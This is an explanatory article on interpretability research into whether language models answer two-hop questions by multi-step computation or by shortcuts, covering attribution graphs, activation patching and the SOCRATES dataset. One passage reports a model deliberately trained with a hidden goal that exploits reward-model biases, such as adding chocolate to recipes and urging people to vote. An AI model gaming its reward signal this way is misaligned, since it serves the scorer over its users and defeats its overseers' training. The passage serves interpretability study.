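# Direct shortcuts and multi-step computation inside language models, and the inconsistent answers they may cause

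## How one network can hold both a short and a long route to an answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a reasonably capable model will predict "Austin", but we can't tell from that answer alone how the model reached it. The network may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, as the sentence requires. Or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin because the two names appear together in many documents, so that seeing one makes the model more likely to predict the other without first identifying the state.

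A network can run both computations at once, and both can make "Austin" a more likely answer. Researchers at Anthropic found signs of both when they traced this prompt through a deployed model. But the two can give different answers if someone rewords the question or changes one of the underlying facts. A model that relies on the association may then contradict its own answers about Texas. It is harder to establish whether this is why language models contradict themselves, and understanding the evidence requires some knowledge of how the networks are built.

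### From words to scores

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96), each with two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For example, an attention head at the position of "is" can give weight to the position of "Dallas" and copy some of its information. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function that suppresses some of the results, and multiplies by a second matrix.

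Each layer adds its result to the vector that came in rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, the vector at a position is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. At the end, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities.

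So a late layer receives more than the output of the layer just below it. The sum can still include the original vector for "Dallas" as well as whatever earlier layers derived from it, and the late layer can respond to either.

### Paths of different lengths

The simplest case has two layers and no nonlinear functions, so that each layer is just a matrix, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Write $x$ for the incoming vector and $I$ for the identity, the operation that leaves a vector alone. The first layer adds $f_1x$ to $x$. The second layer takes that whole sum as its input and adds its own output, which gives

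$$(I+f_2)(I+f_1)x = x + f_1x + f_2x + f_2f_1x.$$

Each term on the right is a path through the network. The term $x$ skips both layers, $f_1x$ and $f_2x$ go through one layer each, and $f_2f_1x$ goes through both. The unembedding is linear too, so the logit for "Austin" is a sum of four numbers, one for each path.

Suppose $f_1$ maps Dallas to Texas and $f_2$ maps Texas to Austin. Then $f_2f_1x$ carries the multi-step route. If $f_2$ also maps Dallas directly to Austin, then $f_2x$ carries the association, and the two contributions add up in the same logit. When they favour different answers, the answer with the larger total logit ranks higher. The matrix $f_2$ can hold both mappings because its input is a sum that contains both Dallas and Texas.

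With $L$ layers the product has $L$ factors, and each path takes either $f$ or $I$ from every factor, so there are $2^L$ paths. The number of paths that go through exactly $k$ layers is the binomial coefficient $\binom{L}{k}$. With three layers, one path goes through no layers, three go through one, three go through two and one goes through all three.

A real prompt has many positions, and attention moves information between them. Elhage and colleagues treat the vectors at all positions as a single object and hold fixed the attention patterns, which are the weights that each position gives to the others. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens and can be expanded as before. They applied this method to very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and found that paths of different lengths had different functions. The path that skips every layer can only link a token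 to its likely successor, such as "Barack" to "Obama", and it tends to supply the pairs that the rest of the network doesn't cover. Paths through one attention head add looser associations. For example, "keep" earlier in a phrase and "in" as the current token together raise the logit of "mind". A characteristic fault of these associations is that a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay".

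The two-layer models also contained what Elhage and colleagues named induction heads. A head in the first layer marks each position with the token that came before it. A head in the second layer uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. In a text that has already mentioned Barack Obama, a second "Barack" would therefore trigger both the short route, which is the memorised pair, and the long route, which is the two-step search. Both would make "Obama" more likely. A two-layer network is about the smallest that could hold both routes.

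The induction head's attention pattern depends on the first head, but the expansion into paths holds attention patterns fixed. The sum of paths can therefore miss part of a multi-step computation. In these models it misses this dependence between heads, which is the most interesting part.

The idea of a deep network as a bundle of paths goes back to work on image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested it by deleting layers from residual networks, whose layers likewise add to a running total. In a conventional 15-layer network, which is a single chain, removing any layer brought accuracy down to chance. In a residual network with 54 modules, removing one made no noticeable difference, except at the few points where the network shrinks the image. This fits the path view, because deleting one module leaves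 half the paths intact. Deleting ten modules leaves $2^{44}$ of the original $2^{54}$ paths, about one in a thousand, yet the error rate was only around 0.2. Veit and colleagues also found that most of the gradient, the signal by which training adjusts the weights, travels along short paths, which in a 110-layer network were 10 to 34 layers deep.

Language models are robust in much the same way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the deletion test on a transformer, where only the first layer proved crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped adjacent layers in eight models, which kept between 72% and 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. This is decent evidence that information doesn't have to pass through every layer in turn, but it is poor evidence about the Dallas example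 because the results are averages over many predictions, a lot of them easy. A model could keep most of its average accuracy while losing every answer that takes two steps.

### Where the algebra stops working

The expansion into separate paths breaks down at every MLP, because a nonlinear function of a sum is generally not the sum of the function's values. For example, suppose a unit outputs $\max(0, u-1)$ and receives 0.6 from one path because the state is Texas and 0.6 from another because the answer should be a capital city. Either input alone produces 0, but together they produce 0.2, which cannot be assigned to either path alone.

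Two nonlinear layers can be expanded exactly only as far as $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))$. This has three terms, compared with four in the linear case, because the last term cannot be split. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that the number of such terms grows only in proportion to depth. The $2^n$ paths that Veit and colleagues count are routes through the wiring diagram, not separate contributions to the answer. Chen and colleagues recover an exponential number of terms by approximating each nonlinear layer around chosen points, using a generalisation of the Taylor series. This leaves a remainder that in general does not vanish, however fine the approximation.

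Normalisation is a smaller complication. Before each layer, a transformer rescales the vector to a standard size by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so when one path adds something large, the contributions of all the others shrink. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a reweighting of the paths, so the contributions still add within one prompt, but their weights vary between prompts. An association between Dallas and Austin could then count for more in one wording of the question than in another, even though the association itself is unchanged.

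One way to avoid both problems is to describe the network on a single prompt rather than in general. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) record the attention patterns and normalisation factors from one run and freeze them. They replace the MLPs with a trained substitute made of features, units that mostly respond to recognisable concepts, and add a correction so that the outputs match the original exactly. These changes make the direct influences between features linear again. In one of their examples, an 18-layer model completes the acronym of an invented body, the National Digital Analytics Group, with "DAG". Features for each word raise other features that promote its initial letter, and those raise the logit of "DAG". The word features also link directly to that logit.

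The substitute may match the original model's outputs but compute them differently, so Ameisen and colleagues also perturb features in the original model and compare the effects. Because the method freezes attention, it cannot explain why the model attended where it did.

### Three things that people call a shortcut

The Dallas prompt is a two-hop question, one whose answer requires chaining two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses the term head entity for what the question names, here Dallas, and bridge entity for the unnamed intermediate, Texas. The answer entity is Austin. If $r_1$ stands for "the state containing" and $r_2$ for "the capital of", then $r_1(\text{Dallas}) = \text{Texas}$ and $r_2(r_1(\text{Dallas})) = \text{Austin}$. The paper's running example is the question of which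 country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The head entity is Johansson, the bridge entity is 1984, and the answer entity is the United States.

A model could easily answer that example correctly without computing any year. Johansson is American, and her name presumably appears near "United States" in many documents, so a model may have learned to link the two names. Yang and colleagues call this learned association from head entity to answer entity a subject-object shortcut.

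A model could also ignore Johansson and guess "United States" because those words very often follow "the country of". The guess would be correct here. Yang and colleagues call this a relation-object shortcut. In the Dallas example, a model using this shortcut would name a frequently mentioned state capital whenever the next words should be a state capital. Replacing the head entity distinguishes this guess from an association between city and capital. If Seattle replaces Dallas, the guess stays the same, whereas a model that associates cities directly with capitals may correctly answer Olympia, still without computing that Seattle is in Washington.

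In engineering, "shortcut" can also mean a connection that skips layers. A network that has computed Texas may use it to make "Austin" more likely directly, or may go through further features that promote the word "Austin". The direct connection is a shortcut in this sense, but the model has still worked out the bridge entity, Texas, and used it, which is all the question requires.

Length in layers is the wrong measure in the other direction too. To get from "Dallas" to "Austin" by pure association, a model may still need several layers to bring the name to the right position and retrieve what goes with it. What separates the cases is whether the route computes the intermediate fact on which the question depends. An association from head to answer does not, and neither does a guess from the wording of the relation, so both are shortcuts in the sense that bears on contradictory answers. A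 layer-skipping connection from the bridge entity is part of a multi-step route. (Nor is a route the same thing as one of the $2^L$ paths; it will usually be a bundle of many.)

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) define shortcuts more broadly in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning. They group factual shortcuts like Dallas-to-Austin with a broad range of surface patterns. In arithmetic, for example, models treat operations as if their order did not matter and fail when the premises are shuffled.

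### Reading an internal state and changing it

A correct answer looks the same whichever route produced it, so researchers have to look inside the network. The less invasive method is decoding, in which a researcher takes the residual stream at a middle layer and either trains a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the relevant US state from it, or applies the final unembedding early to see which words the vector already makes likely (a technique known as the logit lens). Success shows that the information is present in a recoverable form, but not that any later layer uses it. For example, almost any useful representation of Dallas will include the fact that it is in Texas, so a probe could find Texas even in a model that reached "Austin" by association alone.

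In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets, a task in which they knew every relevant variable. Probes could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but deleting the directions the probes had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the one bracket that needed closing cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random connection cut it by 0.014. However, further interventions in the appendix suggest that the decodable directions do help to steer attention. The results also come from tiny models on a task that depends on finding a single token.

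*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a full-sized language model, where the features best aligned with a truthfulness probe need not be the ones that drive behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping certain middle-layer states changes the model's count, even though probes recover little about the count from them.

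This kind of swap is called activation patching, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activity. The researcher then runs it on a second prompt that differs in one chosen respect, overwrites part of the activity with the saved version, and measures how the output changes. For example, the researcher might save activity from the Seattle version of the question, insert some of it into the Dallas run, and check whether the score shifts from "Austin" towards "Olympia". The researcher made the change, so a shift in the output is an effect of it, which no probe can establish. The inserted piece must still be chosen carefully, because a vector that carries both "Seattle" and "Washington" would change the answer by either route.

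The direction of the swap also affects what the experiment can detect. Copying activity from a run that gives the right answer into a corrupted run tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activity into the good run tests whether the original activity was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda compare parallel mechanisms to an OR gate, since either can produce the answer. Breaking one has no effect while the other still works, so a working route can look irrelevant. Restoring them one at a time finds both. In practice, backup mechanisms seldom compensate fully. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components replaced about 70% of the lost contribution to the logit, leaving a detectable drop. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives redundant circuits as one reason to combine patching with deletion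 and with controls that patch unrelated states.

The most useful variant for the Dallas question is path patching, which sends the altered signal to one chosen component and no other. Unlike ordinary patching, it can distinguish a component that affects the output only through an intermediary from one that also affects it directly. This is nearly the same as determining whether Dallas makes "Austin" more likely through Texas or directly.

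## Tracing the two routes in a deployed model

Path patching works best when a researcher already suspects which components carry a route. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published in March 2025, started with fewer assumptions. The researchers first diagrammed whatever their tools could detect influencing the answer to a prompt, then interfered with the model to test the diagram. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model released in October 2024, and their introductory example was the Dallas question.

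They concluded that Haiku reasons in two steps on this question and also has a shortcut. The evidence for the two steps is much better than the evidence for the shortcut because of how they made the diagram.

### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues call the diagram an attribution graph. Each graph covers one prompt and one predicted token. They build the graphs using the method Ameisen and colleagues describe in the companion paper.

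The work starts long before anyone picks a prompt. The individual neurons of an MLP tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be very hard to read. The trained substitute for the MLPs is therefore built from features, and it is called a cross-layer transcoder. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the imitated MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

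$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists how active each of that layer's features is, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$. JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. The features are trained to make $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ match the real MLP output, with a penalty on activity so that few are active at once. Because of the sum, $\hat{y}^{12}$ can depend on a feature that read the residual stream at layer 1, which matters a good deal for whether a shortcut in the graph is real.

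Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a replacement model that roughly copies the original. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded easy ones. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. Error nodes influence later features, but they have no inputs in the graph and nobody knows what they represent. The researchers also keep attention and normalisation frozen, as in the acronym example.

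If a source feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, its edge to a target $t$, which measures its direct influence, is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ sums the contributions of all paths from $s$ to $t$ that don't pass through another feature. These paths can stay in the residual stream at one position or move between positions through attention heads. The weights of the edges coming into a feature sum to its input before the threshold.

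Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To reduce the number, the researchers score each node by its influence on the output along paths of any length, then keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They prune the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

In the last step, a researcher reads passages of text on which each surviving feature is active, labels the feature, and groups features with related roles. "Texas" in the Dallas diagram is one of these groups. It includes a feature that responds to text about law and government in Texas, though only the Texas part matters here. Grouping is a matter of judgement, but Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effect of any intervention, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

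### The Dallas graph

Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate the Texas group. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the names of capital cities in general more likely, which Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups then both make "Austin" more likely, partly through a direct connection to the output and partly through a third group, "say Austin".

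This is the multi-step route, and both of its parts are necessary. "Texas" alone would raise the probability of anything Texan, and "say a capital" alone would raise the probability of Sacramento as much as that of Austin.

The graph also contains the shortcut, made up of positive connections from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features with no Texas feature in between. The Texas features have a direct connection to the output that skips the "say Austin" features, but it belongs to the multi-step route.

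Lindsey and colleagues compare the arrangement to a coherent feedforward loop, a term from Alon's classification of circuits in biology. In a feedforward loop, X acts on Z directly and also acts on Y, which acts on Z. The loop is coherent if the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. Here X is Dallas, Y is Texas and Z is "say Austin". Writing $h$ for the input to the "say Austin" group,

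$$h = A_{\text{Dallas} \to \text{Austin}} + A_{\text{Texas} \to \text{Austin}} + A_{\text{say a capital} \to \text{Austin}} + \dots$$

Dallas counts twice in this sum, once in the first term and once through the activity of Texas in the second.

Some of the terms are negative. Lindsey and colleagues noticed a late-layer feature that lowers the score of "Austin" exactly when "Austin" is the likely next word. They found similar features on other prompts and suspect, but are not sure, that these features regulate how confident the model is.

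### What the interventions establish

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's main connections in Haiku itself. They first inhibited one group of features at a time by clamping those features to a negative multiple of their original activity.

Inhibiting the Dallas features lowered the activity of the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas about the same. Inhibiting "say a capital" led Haiku to complete the sentence with something other than a capital. So Haiku represents the relevant state and the required kind of answer at least partly separately.

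These tests don't separate the two routes that start from Dallas. Inhibiting Dallas cuts off the input to both, so "Austin" would become less likely whether the influence ran through Texas, through the direct connections or through both.

Swapping in features from another prompt is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and it had the same shape, with California in the middle and Sacramento at the end. They then inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

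Neither an association between Dallas and Austin nor a general tendency to name Austin when asked for a capital can produce "Sacramento". Some later part of the network must take a state as input and return its capital. This result concerns the real model's output, so it holds even if many details of the graph are wrong. Other substitutions also worked, although Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to inject features more strongly when the new place was not a US state. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit.

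The swap does not measure how much of the original score for "Austin" came from the shortcut. The Dallas features were still active, so the direct connections presumably kept raising the score for "Austin" while Haiku answered "Sacramento". That answer does not show that the shortcut is weak, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention, and inhibition drives the Texas features below zero, so they actively lower the score for "Austin".

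We can illustrate the problem with invented numbers. Suppose in one model, Texas adds 4 to the score of "Austin" and Dallas directly adds 2. In another model, Texas adds 2 and Dallas directly adds 4. In each model, we clamp Texas to minus twice its normal activity and inject California at twice Texas's normal activity.

| | Texas adds 4, Dallas adds 2 | Texas adds 2, Dallas adds 4 |
|---|---|---|
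| "Austin" before the swap | 6 | 6 |
| "Austin" after the swap | 2 − 8 = −6 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| "Sacramento" after the swap | 8 | 4 |

Both models switch to "Sacramento", although the shortcut supplies a third of the score in one and two thirds in the other. To estimate the shortcut's share, a researcher would have to set the Texas features to exactly zero and measure how much of the score for "Austin" remained. Even then, some of the remainder could come from information about Texas in the error nodes.

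### Basketball and chocolate

In two other cases from the study, routes add up in different ways. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "basketball". One pathway to this answer depends on features for Michael Jordan. Another starts from the word "sport" and makes the names of sports in general more likely.

Ameisen and colleagues found the same arrangement in the 18-layer model, which completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The general pathway raises both basketball and football, while the Jordan pathway raises basketball and lowers football. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group. We would expect this if the two pathways run side by side, since in a chain, suppressing the earlier group would also lower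 the later one. Finding the pattern in two models is some evidence that it isn't peculiar to Haiku, though the same team found it with the same tools.

The general pathway resembles what Yang and colleagues call a relation-object shortcut, a guess based on the question's wording. It would make "basketball" more likely for any athlete. But the question needs only one fact, so there is no bridge entity for the model to skip. In the Jordan case, a guess and a piece of knowledge add to the same score, which is a weaker finding than the one claimed for the Dallas graph.

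A related experiment shows the effect of the guess when the model does not know the person. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Features for sports again made the names of sports more likely, but a competing group of "can't answer" features had more influence and Haiku apologised. They then turned up the features that are normally active for familiar people and questions with known answers. Haiku stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, chess on one occasion.

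The chocolate case comes from a different model, which Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training data described biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit these biases, including some it had never practised exploiting. The ones it had practised included a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where chocolate didn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate".

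The graph for this answer has two kinds of pathway. Features for the general idea of reward-model biases make "chocolate" more likely, both directly and through features for baking ingredients, but this effect is quite weak. Features for cooking topics unrelated to chocolate, such as herbs and aromatics, have a stronger, direct effect. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training built a "hardwired" tendency to mention chocolate in any recipe, in addition to strengthening the general tendency based on reward-model biases.

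Yet when they steered the weak, general pathway negatively, the answer changed to "vegetables". A small contribution can decide the outcome when the runner-up is close behind, so a route's share of the score and its power to change the answer are separate quantities. (The steering also went below zero, which exaggerates what simply removing the pathway would do.)

The evidence only partly supports the idea that practice always produces a hardwired route. The model had never practised adding a rhyme about its own poem, and inhibiting the bias features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%, as that idea predicts. But the model had practised urging people to vote, and it did so in 56% of samples after a question about law schools. Inhibiting the bias features reduced this to 0% in 50 samples, so any direct habit that training had created was not enough to sustain the behaviour.

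### How common parallel routes are

Lindsey and colleagues write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception", and that almost every prompt they investigated showed several pathways. These include pathways that cooperate, compete, or divide up the work. When Haiku adds two numbers, for example, it finds the last digit and the approximate size separately, and it needs both to get the answer. The study doesn't measure how often a shortcut runs beside a multi-step route to the same answer.

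One of its medical examples shows another multi-step route. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, pain below her right ribs and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asks which other symptom to check. Haiku answers "visual disturbances". The symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, which is not named in the prompt, and those features make this answer more likely. The researchers tested the route causally by inhibiting the preeclampsia features. Haiku then suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder, the rival diagnosis in the graph.

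In a second example, a man has fatigue, breathlessness and slightly swollen ankles, and Haiku suggests asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure contribute to the answer and receive input from the symptoms, as they should. Features for acute coronary syndrome also contribute, but the listed symptoms connect to them only weakly, if at all. Lindsey and colleagues say they cannot tell from this graph whether the model is actually comparing the two diagnoses. In general, they found logical steps mixed with many heuristics, some less medically sound than others.

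It is hard to judge how far these findings generalise, because the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they describe as a biased sample and as proof that certain mechanisms exist. They say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The bias could run in either direction. A clear chain such as Dallas, Texas, Austin is easy to recognise, so multi-step routes may be over-represented among the successes. Prompts with dozens of tangled associations may be common among the failures. In other failures, the graph doesn't show the route at all. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that features for text following "(b)" promote the answer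 "B", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns that the method freezes. The graph could look much the same whether the model worked out the date or recognised it.

### Whether the method can invent a shortcut

A direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" means that no other feature lies between them, but the model may still be using an intermediate fact. The edge's weight includes everything the Dallas feature writes, at every layer it writes to, along with whatever attention heads do to that output on the way. If later layers use part of that output as "Texas", the graph will show a direct edge even though the model is using the state, because the features failed to separate the city from its state. I can't see anything in the published graph that rules this out.

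The cross-layer design adds to the problem. Lindsey and colleagues note that it makes connections that skip layers much more prominent. In a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

The steps missing from the cross-layer graph are often just repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and the cross-layer graph reduces them to features in the first layer. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph does not show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the exchange also happens in the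 original model, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents the mechanism. The same problem might affect prompts that involve a city and its state, since that relation is similar to the one between a city and its country.

The training objective encourages this kind of compression. The penalty on a feature's activity depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all its output vectors end to end. If a feature writes equally strongly to ten layers, this vector is $\sqrt{10}$ times as long as for a feature that writes to one layer, so the penalty is at most about 3.2 times as large. A chain of ten separate features, one for each layer, incurs ten times the penalty. The objective does not measure whether the intermediate steps match those of the original model. If the original model turned Dallas into Texas at layer 5 and Texas into Austin at layer 12, a single early feature could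 in principle supply both outputs.

This has a limit, because "Dallas" appears in many sentences unrelated to state capitals, and a feature that wrote "Austin" every time would imitate the MLPs badly. The transcoder would need a more specific feature, which training would favor only if the relevant text was common enough.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, looked at how repetition has this effect in a case where he knew the true mechanism. His network has one layer and computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two units for each number:

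$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network treats every number separately. A transcoder trained on random lists recovered these units almost exactly. Olah then made one particular list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that responds to this list and produces the answer for all three places at once. The original network contains nothing of the kind, so the transcoder had memorised a case that the network computes. Whether such features appeared depended on the product of two things: how often the list was repeated and how strongly training penalised activity.

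Olah partly fixed this problem by penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's. A Jacobian records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah describes the note as very preliminary. A one-layer network also has no intermediate steps, so it cannot show a transcoder skipping one. Still, if the result carries over to language models, transcoders should be most likely to falsely show a memorised answer for text that recurs often in their training data. We would also expect a language model to have learned genuine associations for such text, so the method would be least reliable on the prompts where real shortcuts are most likely.

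Olah points out that a transcoder has to reproduce the model's state after each layer, which limits how far its mechanism can differ from the model's. He compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same program. The limit is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, where a feature from the first layer can help to reproduce the output of the twelfth without any of the computation in between.

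Intervention experiments are of little use for testing the shortcut, because it is a direct edge between two features. Ameisen and colleagues explain that, with attention frozen, a test of a direct edge is nearly forced to succeed, because the experiment adds up the same fixed weights that the graph used. Predictions about effects further along, however, can fail. If feature A activates B and B activates C, then inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically, and the real test is whether C also falls. Predictions about the multi-step route from Dallas are of this second kind, and experiments confirmed them.

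Tests of the method as a whole gave moderately good results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When the researchers disturbed both the real model and the copy, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they agreed considerably less in later layers. The method can also miss a real shortcut if it runs through the error nodes or works by changing what the model attends to.

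So the direct connection from Dallas to Austin is plausible, but the graph alone cannot confirm it. A graph of the same prompt made with per-layer transcoders would be a useful check. If the shortcut appeared only in the cross-layer version, there would be more reason to doubt it.

### Later work on the same questions

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a LessWrong post, also uses the Dallas graph as a worked example. It describes analysing the graph by hand, then proposes a workflow to replace that manual work, which takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. The workflow measures how features respond to additional test prompts and groups them by those responses rather than by their apparent similarity. This addresses the most subjective step in the original method, because it can show whether "Texas" is a fair label for a group. Checking the label does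 not measure how much of the score for "Austin" bypasses the group.

Anthropic has since studied intermediate steps with a different method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to find the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, collectively called the J-space. The paper reports that a model can describe the contents of its J-space, hold them deliberately, use them for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning and pass them on to many different later computations.

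*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that people can describe and reason with a small part of what goes on in their brains, while the rest proceeds automatically. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have developed an analogous division. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the J-space occupies a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary isn't a wholly separate check, because it grew out of several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and the Anthropic paper changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the technique on an open model.

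This division resembles the one between multi-step routes and shortcuts, but it is not the same. If Haiku works out that Dallas is in Texas, "Texas" should appear in the J-space, while a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not require it. But automatic processing can also take many steps, as the handling of grammar presumably does, and "Texas" might appear in the J-space without contributing to the answer. To connect the two distinctions, a researcher could remove "Texas" from the J-space and count how often the model still answered "Austin". The count would be weak evidence if the model could answer the question by guessing, so the researcher would also need to choose the questions carefully.

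## Question sets that rule out shortcuts

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press and colleagues gave models two-hop questions and the two single questions that make up each one. Models often got both single questions right and the two-hop question wrong. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it gets both single questions right.

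The other cases, where the model got the combined question right, don't show that it combined the two facts. As in the Dallas example, it may know both and still answer by association.

Press and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing combinations of facts that they thought were unlikely to appear in training text. Many of their questions were about facts connected to celebrities, such as the capital or calling code of a celebrity's country. Yang and colleagues later checked 8,693 of these questions against Dolma, a public training corpus of more than four billion documents. For 85% of the questions, at least one document contained both the celebrity's name and the answer. The share was 100% for questions about capitals and lowest, at about 21%, for questions whose answer was the country's name in Urdu.

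Models may have used a shortcut on far fewer than the 85% of questions that allowed one. A single shared document among billions would probably teach a model very little. Some matches also look accidental. One category asks for the country's latitude rounded to a whole number, and a number like 38 could easily appear in a long article about a famous person for unrelated reasons. Still, with this many matches, nobody could use the dataset to show that a model had combined two facts.

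### How SOCRATES removes the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a replacement called SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". They started with pairs of facts from the public database Wikidata in which the bridge entity is a city, a country, a university or a year. They avoided relations with only a few possible answers, such as a person's blood type, because a model could guess the answer. They also dropped pairs with an obvious second connection between the head entity and the answer. This rules out the Scarlett Johansson question, since the answer is also the country where she was born.

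A model can also guess the bridge entity from a name. For example, it could guess that the University of Washington is in the United States without knowing anything about the university. Yang and colleagues therefore had two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, guess the country from the name alone, and removed every case that either model guessed correctly. About 100,000 questions remained.

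The next step was meant to rule out direct associations between the head entity and the answer, and it removed most of the remaining questions. Most developers don't publish their training data, so Yang and colleagues searched six public corpora containing about 4.8 billion different documents. They discarded a question if any name for the head entity appeared in the same document as any name for the answer. This left about 32,000 questions, most of them with a year as the bridge entity. After removing many of the year questions, they had 7,232 questions of 17 types.

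A search of documents can't detect guesses based on a question's wording, because different models guess differently. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested each model on cut-down versions of the question. For the Johansson question, one version would replace her name with "the person", and another would leave out the birth and ask only about "the year". If a model answered both the full question and a cut-down version correctly, they excluded the question for that model as guessable.

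The researchers also excluded correct answers in which the model listed several candidates or wrote the bridge entity first. Chat models tend to write out their steps unless told otherwise, so the researchers instructed them to fill in a blank and write nothing else.

### Latent composability

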